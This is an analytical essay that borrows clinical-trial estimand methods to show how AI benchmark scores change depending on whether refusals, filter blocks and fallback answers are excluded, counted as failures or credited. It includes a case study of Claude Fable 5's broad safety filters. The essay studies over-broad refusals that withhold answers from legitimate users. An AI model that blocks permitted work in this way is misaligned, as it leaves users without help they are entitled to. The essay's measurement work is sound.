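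A review of such studies, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found that missing participants were associated with exaggerated effects in some studies and understated effects in others. Exclusions probably make new treatments look slightly better on average, but neither the size nor the direction of the bias is predictable in a given trial. The average is also a poor guide to AI benchmarks, where a far larger share of the data can be missing. The median trial with exclusions in the arthritis study dropped 7.2% of its patients, while Fable 5 refused 17% of MedQA and over 99% of RareBench.

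### When exclusion does no harm

Some exclusions are harmless. Kahan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator*, worked out when, for trials that drop participants who never begin treatment. Let $Y^{(1)}$ be a participant's outcome if assigned to the new treatment and $Y^{(0)}$ the outcome if assigned to the control. Let $I^{(1)}$ and $I^{(0)}$ equal 1 if the participant would begin treatment under each assignment, and 0 otherwise. The modified analysis aims at

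$$E\big(Y^{(1)}-Y^{(0)} \,\big|\, I^{(1)}=I^{(0)}=1\big),$$

which is the average effect among people who would begin treatment in either group. Statisticians call such a subgroup a principal stratum. The effect in that subgroup may differ from the effect in everyone the trial enrolled.

The analysis can be biased even for this narrower target. After the exclusions, both groups contain people who would begin whichever treatment they were assigned, but the new-treatment group also contains people who would begin only the new treatment, and the control group also contains people who would begin only the control. If these last two sets of people differ, the comparison is biased. There is no such bias if everyone who fails to begin one treatment would also have failed to begin the other.

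Kahan and colleagues give examples of trials where leaving participants out should not bias the result, and others where it could. FLO-ELA compared two ways of deciding how much fluid to give patients during emergency abdominal surgery. A few operations were cancelled, but surgeons mostly didn't know a patient's group when they made that decision, so excluding those patients should be safe. The same is true of MIST2, a trial of a drug for infections around the lungs in which neither patients nor doctors knew who had the placebo. Exclusion is riskier in COPERS, which compared a group course on managing pain with usual care, because nobody can tell which usual-care patients would have attended the course. It is also riskier in SWAP, which offered either group sessions or a nurse's appointments for losing weight, because participants knew which they had been offered and some might turn up for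 one and not the other.

A comparison of a model with and without a safeguard fails the test even more clearly than SWAP does. In the 100-item example, all 20 sensitive items "begin" under the original model and none do under the safer one. Kahan and colleagues suggest a large difference between groups in the share who never begin as one warning sign. Equal shares don't rule out a problem, though. In the invented case, Models X and Y each refused 30% of a benchmark but refused different items.

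### Where benchmarks differ from trials

Trial researchers never see what a patient would have done in the other group, but evaluators can run both models on every item. The 5-point loss on the items both models answered in the 100-item example therefore measures the principal stratum effect directly, whereas Kahan and colleagues needed an assumption they could not fully test. Evaluators also don't need randomisation, because both models get the same questions.

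This advantage is limited because a model may refuse an item on one run and answer it on the next, or answer after a change of wording, as Fable 5 did on some RareBench cases. The set of common items therefore depends on the wording and the number of attempts. Kahan and colleagues argue that people who would begin treatment in either group are often the right ones to study, since a patient whose operation is cancelled has no use for a method of giving fluids during surgery. But a biologist whose question the model refuses still needs an answer, and common items leave out these requests, on which the safeguard had its largest effect.

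The analogy between patients who drop out and questions a model refuses is weakest on what a missing value means. When an arthritis patient stops coming to the clinic, the patient still has some level of pain, but the researchers don't know what it is. A refusal can hide a value in the same way when the score is meant to measure what the model knows. But if the score is meant to measure what the user got, nothing is missing, because receiving no answer is the outcome. The surgery trial is a better parallel in that case than the arthritis trials, because a stroke on the operating table was a result of surgery and belonged in the count.

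When researchers want to measure what a model knows, marking a refusal wrong amounts to filling in a missing value. According to SPIRIT 2025, filling in missing outcomes allows an intention-to-treat analysis but avoids bias only under strong assumptions. Trial guidelines now distinguish five strategies for handling events that interfere with an outcome, and the choice among them depends on what the researchers want to know.

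Fallback also has a close counterpart in trials. If a patient assigned to a new drug switches to the old one, intention-to-treat analysis still counts the patient's outcome in the new drug's group, even though the old drug helped produce it. The matching figure for a benchmark is the as-delivered score, the share of all items correct when the evaluator counts whatever reply the user received, including one from a fallback model.

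### Claims of no meaningful loss

Intention-to-treat analysis gets its reputation for caution from trials meant to show that a new treatment is better. A developer who reports that a safeguard causes "no meaningful capability loss" is instead making what medicine calls a non-inferiority claim, which is that the new treatment is no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. A hospital might accept a slightly less effective drug, for example, if it has fewer side effects.

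Participants who don't take their assigned treatment make the two groups more alike, so including them tends to understate both good and bad effects, as Furberg notes. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* explains that an analysis that includes them measures the effect of offering a treatment, which can be smaller than the effect of receiving it as planned. This dilution makes it harder to show that a treatment is superior but easier to show that it is non-inferior.

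Suppose the old drug cures 80% of the people who take it and the new one cures 70%, and the margin is 8 points. The new drug is worse by more than the margin. Now suppose that 30% of each group never take their pills and recover at the same rate in both groups. If a share $a$ of each group takes the treatment and the loss among those people is $\Delta$, the intention-to-treat analysis measures

$$a\,\Delta = 0.7 \times 10 = 7 \text{ points.}$$

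Carelessness can make it easier for a new drug to pass a trial meant to show that it is safe. Temple observes that poor data add noise, which generally obscures effects, and that this hurts a company trying to show that its drug works but not necessarily one trying to show that its drug is safe. A developer measuring the capability lost to a safety measure is usually in the second company's position, since it hopes to find little loss. If the test software garbles a tenth of the replies from the models with and without the safety measure, the measured loss shrinks.

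Per-protocol analysis excludes people who didn't take their treatment, so they don't dilute the measured effect. Abraha and colleagues call it "particularly useful" for interpreting non-inferiority trials. However, people who take their pills faithfully can differ from those who don't, and Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, warn that simple per-protocol analyses usually introduce selection bias. Neither per-protocol nor intention-to-treat analysis is automatically the cautious choice, so it makes sense to run both and to be suspicious if their results differ.

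Even that advice needs changing for benchmarks. Suppose the 100-item example has a margin of 8 points and a fallback model that answers 6 of the 20 refused items correctly.

| Treatment of the 20 refused items | Original model | Safer model | Measured loss (points) | Within the margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out of the safer model's score only | 80% | 85% | −5 | Yes |
| Left out of both scores | 90% | 85% | 5 | Yes |
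| Fallback answers counted (as-delivered) | 80% | 74% | 6 | Yes |
| Counted as failures | 80% | 68% | 12 | No |

The as-delivered score, the closest match to intention-to-treat, passes. That is fair for a claim about the whole service but not for one about the model alone. The closest match to a per-protocol analysis, which drops the refused items from both scores, also passes. But per-protocol analysis in a drug trial removes people on whom the treatment had no chance to act, whereas in a benchmark it removes the items on which the safeguard acted most.

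Counting refusals as failures is the strictest rule in the table, but only because the original model refused nothing. If that model had already refused the same 20 items, the scores would be 72% and 68%, a loss of 4 points. The scores would not show any damage the new training did to the knowledge needed for those 20 items.

Most of the dilution in this example comes from the 80 ordinary items. On the 20 sensitive items alone, the original model scores 40% and the service with fallback scores 30%, a 10-point loss that exceeds the margin. An evaluator who wants a cautious test of non-inferiority should therefore apply the margin to the sensitive items separately as well as to the whole benchmark.

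A non-inferiority claim takes many items to support because the whole confidence interval for the loss must lie within the margin. Finding no statistically significant difference is much weaker evidence. With two scores near 80% on 100 items each, treated as independent, the 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of the measured difference. Even if the two models had the same score, such a test could not rule out an 8-point loss. Comparing the models item by item usually narrows the interval, but 20 sensitive items would still be too few for most margins a buyer would care about.

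## Five quantities an evaluation could be measuring

A margin of 8 points means little until the evaluator has stated which loss it applies to. Drug regulators had the same difficulty with trials, and responded by asking companies to define the quantity before choosing the analysis. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines, set out the rules in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). An estimand is an exact description of the effect a trial sets out to estimate.

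Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, show what can go wrong when a study doesn't define its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. In a trial comparing the asthma drug dupilumab with a placebo, the analysts treated every lung measurement as missing once a patient had stopped the drug early or needed rescue treatment (extra medicine for a flare-up). Their statistical model in effect filled the gaps with what it predicted for patients who had carried on as planned. The result therefore described what would happen if everyone kept taking dupilumab and nobody needed rescue treatment. Because the investigators analysed the trial by intention-to-treat, a reader would assume that the result covered whatever happened to patients after those events. Readers of a benchmark score labelled "accuracy" can likewise assume that it covers refused questions when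 it doesn't.

### The parts of an estimand

Kahan and colleagues divide an estimand into five parts. The table lists these parts for FLO-ELA, the trial of fluids during emergency surgery, and for a test of a safety intervention.

| Part | FLO-ELA | Test of a safety intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | Fluids guided by a heart monitor, or usual care | The model with the intervention, or without it |
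| Population | Patients aged 50 or over who would have emergency bowel surgery in either group | The benchmark items, and the requests they stand for |
| Outcome | Days alive and out of hospital within 90 days | Whether the reply is correct |
| Intercurrent events | Cancelled surgery; monitor unused or used wrongly | Refusal, block or fallback |
| Summary measure | Ratio of the two average numbers of days | Difference between the two percentages correct |

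The treatment in a benchmark can be a single model or a whole service, so it needs to be defined with particular care. ICH lets a trial define its treatment as drug A plus drug B as needed, in which case changes in the dose of B no longer count as intercurrent events. Similarly, a fallback is part of the treatment if the treatment is defined as "Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked requests". It is an intercurrent event if the treatment is Fable 5 alone, and the evaluator then needs a rule for handling it.

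An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and affects whether an outcome exists or what it means. A refusal is an example, because it leaves either no answer to mark or, if there is a fallback, an answer written by another model.

ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data. If the evaluator's internet connection drops and the harness loses a reply, the model did answer, and running the item again will usually recover an answer. A refusal is different because customers will get refusals too. ICH warns that a trial that suppresses events common in medical practice may be a poorer guide to that practice, and it does not treat intercurrent events as a flaw that good design should remove. Rerunning refused items with a more neutral prompt, as Okonkwo and colleagues did on RareBench, can help show what a model knows, but the resulting score no longer describes what a customer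 would have received from the original prompt.

One study can use different strategies for different events. FLO-ELA's estimand leaves out patients who would not have surgery but keeps patients whose doctors used the monitor wrongly, since doctors will also make that mistake in ordinary practice. ICH also lets a trial separate events by cause, such as stopping a drug because of side effects or because it isn't working, as long as the records show the cause. An evaluator could likewise use one rule for blocks and another for replies of "I don't know".

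### The 100 items with a filter and a fallback

Suppose that in the original 100-item example, a filter blocks only the 20 sensitive items, which the model itself refused before. Safety training still lowers the number of correct answers on the 80 ordinary items from 72 to 68. A fallback model answers the 20 blocked items and gets 4 right, 2 fewer than the fallback in the non-inferiority example. In a separate run with the filter off, the safer model gets 6 of the 20 right, compared with 8 for the original model.

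As before, $r$ is the share of items that the safer model doesn't answer. The original model's accuracy is $p_{0A}$ on the items the safer model answers and $p_{0R}$ on the rest, and the safer model's accuracy on the items it answers is $p_{1A}$. Let $v$ be the average credit that the evaluator gives the safer model for a blocked item. The measured cost is then

$$\text{cost} = (1-r)(p_{0A}-p_{1A}) + r\,(p_{0R}-v) = 0.04 + 0.20\,(0.40-v).$$

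The loss on ordinary items contributes 4 points for any $v$. The rest of the total loss depends on how much credit the blocked items receive.

| Score | ICH strategy | Credit for a blocked item, $v$ | Original model | Safer model | Cost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As-delivered | Treatment policy | Fallback's accuracy, $f$ = 4/20 | 80% | 72% | 8 |
| Refusal-as-failure | Composite | 0 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
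| Safeguards-off | Hypothetical | Accuracy with the filter off, $h$ = 6/20 | 80% | 74% | 6 |
| Common items | Principal stratum | None, as both models drop the item | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Naive exclusion | None | $p_{1A}$ = 68/80 | 80% | 85% | −5 |

Naive exclusion, in the last row, is misleading because it leaves the blocked items out of only the safer model's score, which has the same effect as crediting that model with 85% of them. The original model gets only 40% of those items right, and the safer model gets 30% with its filter off.

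The scores on all 100 items also show where the loss arises. Safety training lowers the score from 80% to 74%, the filter lowers it to 68% by stopping 6 correct answers, and the fallback raises it to 72%. An evaluator who publishes only the overall 8-point drop leaves out the separate 6-point losses from training and filtering.

### Scoring what the user receives

Under a *treatment policy* strategy, researchers use the final outcome whatever happened along the way. In a benchmark, this gives the as-delivered score, $(1-r)\,p_{1A} + r f$. It suits a buyer who wants to know how many more requests will fail after switching to the safer service.

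The data are easy to collect. The evaluator sends each item through the service as a customer would and grades whatever comes back. The settings have to match the customer's, so if a fallback runs in the chat app but not for programs that call the model directly, the two groups need separate scores.

This strategy needs an outcome to measure, so ICH says it generally can't be used when a patient dies. A block with no fallback raises the same problem, because it leaves no answer to score. If an evaluator marks the empty reply wrong, they have switched to a composite strategy, and the as-delivered and refusal-as-failure scores are then the same.

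The main weakness of the as-delivered score is that it credits the tested model with another model's work. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in PIONEER 1, a trial that compared the diabetes drug semaglutide with a placebo. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take rescue medicine, and more patients in the placebo group needed it. Comparing everyone's final blood sugar therefore compares semaglutide plus any rescue medicine with placebo plus any rescue medicine, which can make semaglutide look less effective than it is.

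In a test of a filter, only the safer model has a fallback, so a better fallback makes the filter look cheaper:

| Blocked items the fallback gets right | As-delivered score | Measured cost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | 68% | 12 |
| 4 of 20 | 72% | 8 |
| 8 of 20 | 76% | 4 |
| 12 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
| 14 of 20 | 82% | −2 |

The filter blocks the same 20 items in every row. A developer could halve its reported capability loss, from 8 points to 4, by upgrading the fallback without changing the filter. The lower figure would fairly describe the service, because customers would be better off, but it would not be evidence that the filter had become more precise. ICH warns that later use of another medicine can make the results of a non-inferiority trial misleading in the same way.

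ICH suggests reporting how often the event occurred alongside the effect. Here that would be an 8-point loss in capability, with 20% of answers coming from the fallback. It also helps to know what the fallback answered. If it answers dangerous questions well, the measured loss will be small because the filter provides very little protection.

### Counting a refusal as a bad outcome

A *composite* strategy makes the intercurrent event part of the outcome, so a question counts as a success only if the model under test answers it correctly itself. This gives the refusal-as-failure score, $(1-r)\,p_{1A}$, which suits someone comparing models, or a customer whose sensitive questions are too hard for the fallback.

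Drury and colleagues give a medical case that closely resembles fallback. The SYNAPSE trial tested mepolizumab, a drug meant partly to spare people with nasal polyps from surgery. Surgery usually improves polyp and blockage scores, so a patient could have good final scores even though the drug had failed. Counting surgery as a poor outcome avoids this problem. A correct fallback answer is like the surgery, because it helps the user but shows that the tested model did not do the task.

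If the service doesn't reveal which replies came from the fallback, the evaluator will end up publishing an as-delivered score under the wrong name.

Even with good records, a single score combines two kinds of loss, wrong answers and blocked ones, which a developer would fix in different ways. A model that answers all 100 items and gets 32 wrong scores 68%. So does the safer model in the example, which gets 12 wrong and has 20 blocked. Kahan and colleagues raise the same concern about the asthma trial. If stopping treatment counted as a low lung reading, the result would mix differences in lung function with differences in how many patients stopped.

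They also advise against a composite strategy for events that can occur in only one treatment group, because the outcome would then have a different definition in each group. Only the safer model has a filter, so this objection applies if the outcome is meant to be what the model knows. A block would then count as ignorance for the safer model and could never do so for the original. The objection has much less force if the outcome is a correct answer delivered to the user, because that definition is the same for both models, even though nothing blocks the original model's answers.

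In *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to counting a stopped treatment as a failure, which is that a drug could then appear to work better merely because people find it easier to keep taking. Similarly, a developer can raise a score that counts refusals as failures by making a model more willing to answer, without teaching it anything. That would still be a real improvement for a user who had been getting refusals, so the objection matters mainly to researchers who want to measure knowledge.

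### Switching the safeguard off

A *hypothetical* strategy uses the outcome that would have occurred without the intercurrent event. For a filter, this is the safeguards-off score, $(1-r)\,p_{1A} + r h$. It helps researchers check whether safety training damaged the model's abilities. Security teams also need it, because anyone who gets around the filter can use the unfiltered model.

ICH says researchers must spell out the imagined scenario. Its example is the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medicine is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "Without safeguards" is just as vague. It could mean the safer model with its filter off, which gets 6 of the 20 sensitive items right, or the original model before safety training, which gets 8. It could also mean a service for approved users with a looser filter, which would give a third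 result.

Trial researchers have to estimate this outcome, and Kahan and colleagues point out that the trial's own data can't test the assumptions behind the estimate. A developer can turn the filter off and rerun the items. This makes the hypothetical strategy far more reliable for benchmarks than for trials, at least for people with that access. Outside evaluators may have to rely on the developer's figures or on a less restricted version of the same model, such as Mythos 5 in the case of Fable 5. Without either, they can only put bounds on the score.

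Turning off a filter doesn't undo refusal training. If the model itself declined all 20 sensitive items, as in the original example, it would still decline them and its score would stay at 68%. An evaluator who called this score the model's underlying ability would be treating refusals as inability to answer.

The score also describes a product that ordinary customers can't buy. ICH has little interest in how patients would have done if they had stayed on a drug they stopped because of a bad reaction, since real patients will keep having such reactions. The 74% safeguards-off score is equally irrelevant to a virologist whose questions the filter will always block.

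### Comparing only the questions both models answer

A *principal stratum* strategy restricts the population to the items that both models answer, here 80. The capability loss is $p_{0A}-p_{1A}$, the same 5 points as before, or 4 fewer correct answers among the 80 items. Researchers can use this figure to study the side effects of safety training on ordinary work, and they need only item-by-item results from both models to calculate it.

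Kahan and colleagues show how such a result can mislead doctors. Suppose dupilumab caused side effects so severe that most patients stopped taking it, but helped the few who could tolerate it. The effect in those few would be positive, but doctors can't identify them in advance, so prescribing the drug on that evidence would mostly cause side effects.

Some users can predict better than those doctors which questions a model will refuse, because refusals often depend on the subject. A zebrafish laboratory, for example, could reasonably rely on a common-items comparison for Fable 5.1, which never refused zebrafish work in LatchBio's tests. Like the doctors, users whose questions fall near the boundary of what a model refuses may not find out whether it will answer until they ask.

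The set of common items also depends on which models are in the comparison. In the earlier example, Model X refused 30 easy items and Model Y refused 30 hard ones, which left only 40 of the 100 that both answered. Adding a third model could shrink the set further. If an evaluator compares the models in pairs, each pair has its own set of items, so a win for X over Y and a win for Y over Z don't establish that X would beat Z. ICH recommends reporting the share of patients in the stratum, and evaluators should likewise report the share of the benchmark that a common-items score covers. That share is 80% in the running example but at most 0.6% for any comparison involving Fable 5 on RareBench, where it answered 7 of 1,122 cases.

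### Giving credit for work before a block

A *while-on-treatment* strategy counts the outcome up to the intercurrent event. It makes the most sense for agents, which may do a lot of work before a filter stops them. Let $V_i(t)$ be the credit an agent has earned on task $i$ after $t$ steps. If a filter blocks the task at step $B_i$, and the task would otherwise end at step $T_i$, the average score over $n$ tasks is

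$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\big(\min(B_i,\,T_i)\big).$$

This figure is useful to someone who can take over a half-finished analysis or pass it to another model. To measure it, the evaluator needs tasks with checkpoints that earn partial credit and a log of when each block occurred. If a benchmark grades only the final result, a blocked task earns nothing and the score equals the refusal-as-failure score. The two scores are also equal for the 100 items if an input filter blocks the sensitive ones before the model writes anything, so the capability loss is again 12 points.

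Whether blocked stages count as failures can reverse the result. Imagine a task with ten stages, where an agent gets 90% of the first five right and 50% of the last five, which are harder. Without a filter, it gets 7 stages right on average. With a filter that always blocks it after the fifth stage, it gets 4.5. Its score falls from 70% to 45% if all ten stages count, but rises from 70% to 90% if only attempted stages count.

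Kahan and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If asthma patients' lungs get worse over time whatever they take, and dupilumab makes more of them stop treatment early, the dupilumab group will contribute more early readings, which could make the drug look beneficial even if it doesn't help.

Fleming and colleagues describe a harsher hypothetical case. A quarter of the patients in a trial are frail and do worse than the rest, but researchers can't tell who they are at the start. The new treatment helps nobody and harms the frail patients, who soon stop taking it. An analysis limited to time on treatment would compare a mostly vigorous treated group with a control group that is still a mix of vigorous and frail patients. An evaluator who scores only the tasks an agent finished makes the same mistake if the filter tends to stop the agent on hard tasks.

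Partial credit also makes sense only if unfinished work is worth something. Half a literature review may be useful, but a half-finished database migration can leave a company worse off than if the agent had never started.

### Refusals that are right

The main objection to counting refusals as failures is that some refusals are correct. A model should decline to help someone make a nerve agent, and it should abstain when it can't reliably give a drug's dose. Marking both as errors seems to penalise good behaviour and reward reckless answers.

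The best way to handle dangerous requests is to choose the benchmark items carefully. A capability benchmark should include only tasks that the developer wants the model to do for its users. Requests the model should decline belong in a separate safety test, where a refusal counts as a success. Reviewers should sort the items before they see any model's replies, based only on each item's content and the intended users.

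Suppose reviewers decide that 5 of the 20 sensitive items are too dangerous for a public service to answer, and that the original model got 2 of them right. Removing those 5 items leaves 95, and the refusal-as-failure cost becomes

$$\frac{78}{95}-\frac{68}{95} = 82.1\% - 71.6\% = 10.5 \text{ points}.$$

Removing the 5 items doesn't bring back the bias from selective exclusion, because they are removed from both models' scores for a reason unrelated to how either model replied. ICH likewise allows a trial to define its population by characteristics measured before treatment. If the reviewers waited to see which items the filter blocked, they could remove all of them and make most of the measured capability loss disappear.

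Reviewers will disagree about some items. A question about how a piece of malware spreads may be routine for a network defender and useful to an attacker, and the text alone may not show which of them is asking. An evaluator can publish the result with and without the disputed items. A filter can be worth having even though some legitimate users lose answers they needed, but an evaluation should still count those losses.

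Honest uncertainty calls for a different scoring rule. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from 2024, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its summary figures is an F-score, which combines the share correct among all questions with the share correct among those attempted. If $c$ is the number correct, $i$ the number incorrect and $n$ the number not attempted,

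$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

The formula effectively counts an unattempted question as half a question. In the running example, the original model scores 80% and the safer model scores 136/180, or about 76%, so the measured drop in capability is about 4 points.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that the company Artificial Analysis published in 2025, penalises errors directly. Its main index gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. More generally, suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model has a probability $q$ of being right. Answering then has a positive expected value if

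$$q - k(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points only if it is more than 75% likely. An evaluator can therefore set the penalty to match the harm a wrong answer would do, which is much greater for a drug dose than for the year a film came out.

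These rules work for abstention, but they can make a safety filter look better than it is. On the AA-Omniscience scale, the original model in the example scores 80 − 20 = 60. The safer model with its filter on, and with no fallback, scores 68 − 12 = 56. With the filter off, it would get 6 more answers right and 14 more wrong, and would score 74 − 26 = 48. The filter seems to improve the model by 8 points only because it happens to block a subject in which the model is usually wrong.

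A user who would have acted on those 14 wrong answers benefits from the filter. But the filter blocks by subject, so it would also block a subject in which the model was nearly always right. An evaluator should therefore record "I don't know" separately from "I can't help with that" and give credit for abstaining only when the model was unsure. Clinical trials can similarly separate patients who stop because of side effects from those who stop because a drug isn't working.

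### The dispute over which quantities are useful

Statisticians disagree about whether the hypothetical and principal stratum strategies are useful for making decisions. Fleming and colleagues, who include three members of the FDA's statistics office, think too many trials have used them for their main analysis since ICH published the addendum. They object that the estimates usually depend on strong, untestable assumptions. They also doubt that the results are relevant, since a doctor can't tell which stratum a patient belongs to, and a world without rescue medicine may never exist. They make an exception for hypothetical conditions that may actually occur, such as the end of a pandemic. For most main analyses they prefer the treatment policy strategy, with events such as death counted as part of the outcome.

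Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), who all work for drug companies or advise them, disagree in *Commentary on Fleming et al*. They argue that if a patient gives up a useless drug and then does well on another, the good result is credited to the useless drug under treatment policy. They also point out that treatment policy needs untestable assumptions of its own when patients leave a trial, because researchers must guess which treatments they received afterwards. A European guideline on diabetes drugs proposes a hypothetical strategy for patients who take rescue medicine, so at least some regulators see a use for it.

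Many researchers never state their choice. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, a systematic review, could determine how trials handled intercurrent events in only 125 cases (49% of its sample), and only four of those trials stated their strategy explicitly. Treatment policy was the most common strategy, but of 24 trials in which patients died, 19 had in effect estimated what would have happened if nobody had died. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for trials, describes estimands but notes that there was no consensus on requiring them.

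The objection about untestable assumptions is much weaker for benchmarks, because a developer can measure both quantities directly. The objection about relevance remains, and the answer depends on the reader. A safeguards-off score describes the model available to an approved user without the filter, or to an attacker who has got past it, but not to an ordinary customer. Keene and colleagues' complaint about misplaced credit is stronger for benchmarks than for many trials, because usually only the filtered model has a fallback to help it.

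A regulator deciding whether to require the filter needs to compare the safety-trained model with and without it. The original model is the wrong baseline because it also lacks the safety training. In the example, the filter lowers the score by 2 points with the fallback (from 74% to 72%) and by 6 points without it (from 74% to 68%). The 8-point as-delivered cost includes 6 points from safety training, which dropping the filter would not recover.

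## One model, several scores: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published part of such a comparison on June 9, 2026, when it released one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, states that the two share the same weights, the model's learned numbers. Fable adds filters and can pass blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Because both forms went through the same safety training, any gap between their scores on the same test should come from the filters, the fallback to Opus 4.8 or chance.

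### What a blocked user receives

Fable's new filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and "distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. For the first two days, the safeguard on AI development altered the model's abilities instead of rerouting the request.

Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. Its launch announcement argued that the same request can come from a security professional or a criminal, and that people who could profit from an attack will try hard to get around a filter. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It no longer thought that was enough, partly because Mythos-class models had predicted how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models had. That skill is useful in gene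 therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable therefore fell back on most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

The same blocked question can get an answer in Anthropic's own apps and a refusal through the API (the interface for software). In the apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. The API by default returns a refusal with a code giving the reason, and developers have to opt in if they want fallback to another model.

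Anthropic used both settings. It ran its capability tests of Fable with fallback, but turned fallback off for a graph of cyberattack tasks in the announcement, where Fable made no progress on any of them. Turning fallback off is a sensible way to show what the filter stops, but it doesn't reflect the app, where blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says elsewhere that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

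### Four tests in common

The summary table in the system card has 26 rows of results. Fifteen give a score for Mythos but not Fable, and seven give one for Fable but not Mythos. Only four allow a direct comparison:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos minus Fable (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
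| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 |

The Mythos column shows scores with safeguards off, and the Fable column shows scores for the model as delivered. The filters lowered scores by almost nothing on the first three tests, and Fable kept nearly all of Mythos's 11-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. This fits Anthropic's claim that Fable is effectively Mythos when no filter triggers.

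Terminal-Bench is more interesting because the filters triggered often. Anthropic ran each of its 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable's trials a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. In the other trials the two forms should do equally well on average, so the whole loss has to come from the trials that fell back. Using the earlier notation, where $r$ is the share diverted, $p_{0R}$ is Mythos's accuracy on those trials and $f$ is the accuracy of the runs that Opus 4.8 finished,

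$$r\,(p_{0R}-f) = 0.037, \quad\text{so}\quad p_{0R}-f = \frac{0.037}{0.209} \approx 0.18.$$

The overall loss of 3.7 points amounts to about 18 points on the tasks where the filter triggered, far more than the 5.3 points by which Opus 4.8 trails Mythos on the whole benchmark. If Opus 4.8 had trailed by only 5.3 points on the diverted trials too, the overall loss would have been about 1 point. Perhaps the filters pick out tasks on which Opus 4.8 is unusually weak, or perhaps a model does worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work. Chance may also explain some of the loss. If the trials are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 3.7-point difference is about 4.5 points either way, but repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result, which would narrow the margin.

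Anthropic didn't publish a Terminal-Bench score that counts refusals as failures, but its figures imply one between 63.4% and 79.1%. The upper limit is the share of trials that Fable finished alone, and the lower limit assumes that Opus 4.8 succeeded in every trial diverted to it. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, so Fable would score lower than its fallback model if refusals counted as failures, although it scores higher when the fallback's successes are included.

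### The missing scores

Anthropic says it chose which form to test "depending on context", using Mythos to show the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to match what the public would experience. Some of the 15 blank cells for Fable are in subjects the filters cover, such as BioMysteryBench, a biology test. Others are for research mathematics and for searching long lists of connected nodes, which are unlikely to trigger a filter. The blanks are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was hiding bad results.

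Three of the four shared tests are about programming and the fourth is about using a computer, so the table can't show how much the filters lower scores in biology or chemistry. The four losses average about 1 point, but that average leaves out the subjects where the filters trigger most, which is selective exclusion of whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

Anthropic did explain why it reported no separate ProgramBench result for Fable. An agent taking this test receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way, and the cyber filters block that kind of task. Mythos passed 84% to 93% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%, depending on how many working sessions the agent had.

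Every ProgramBench task was blocked, so Fable has no answered-only score. Counting blocks as failures gives it zero, a loss of 84 to 93 points. With fallback, the loss would be about 5 points if Opus 4.8 did as well as it does alone, but that score would measure Opus 4.8, not Fable. Leaving out Fable's score was reasonable, and the sentence explaining why is more useful to a customer than the as-delivered score would have been.

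One outside score, from the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning, is missing for an unrelated reason. Anthropic required all users of the new models to let it keep their prompts and the replies for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified evaluation because keeping the prompts would have exposed its private questions.

### The rules outside evaluators chose

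Companies that rank models could test Fable but not Mythos, so they had no safeguards-off score of their own for comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had access before the launch, let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable's filters stopped. Vals AI made the same choice after many refusals on biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and it also published scores that counted refusals as failures. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where fallback was automatic. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, dropped the refused tasks for both of the models it compared.

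| Evaluator | Test | Quantity measured | Fable 5's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, ten tests | As-delivered | 64.9 |
| Vals AI | GPQA Diamond, science questions | As-delivered | 93.18% |
| Vals AI | GPQA Diamond, science questions | Refusal-as-failure | 55.56% |
| Sun and colleagues | Agents' Last Exam | As-delivered | 22.0% |
| Tessl | 917 coding-agent scenarios | Common items | 92.9 |

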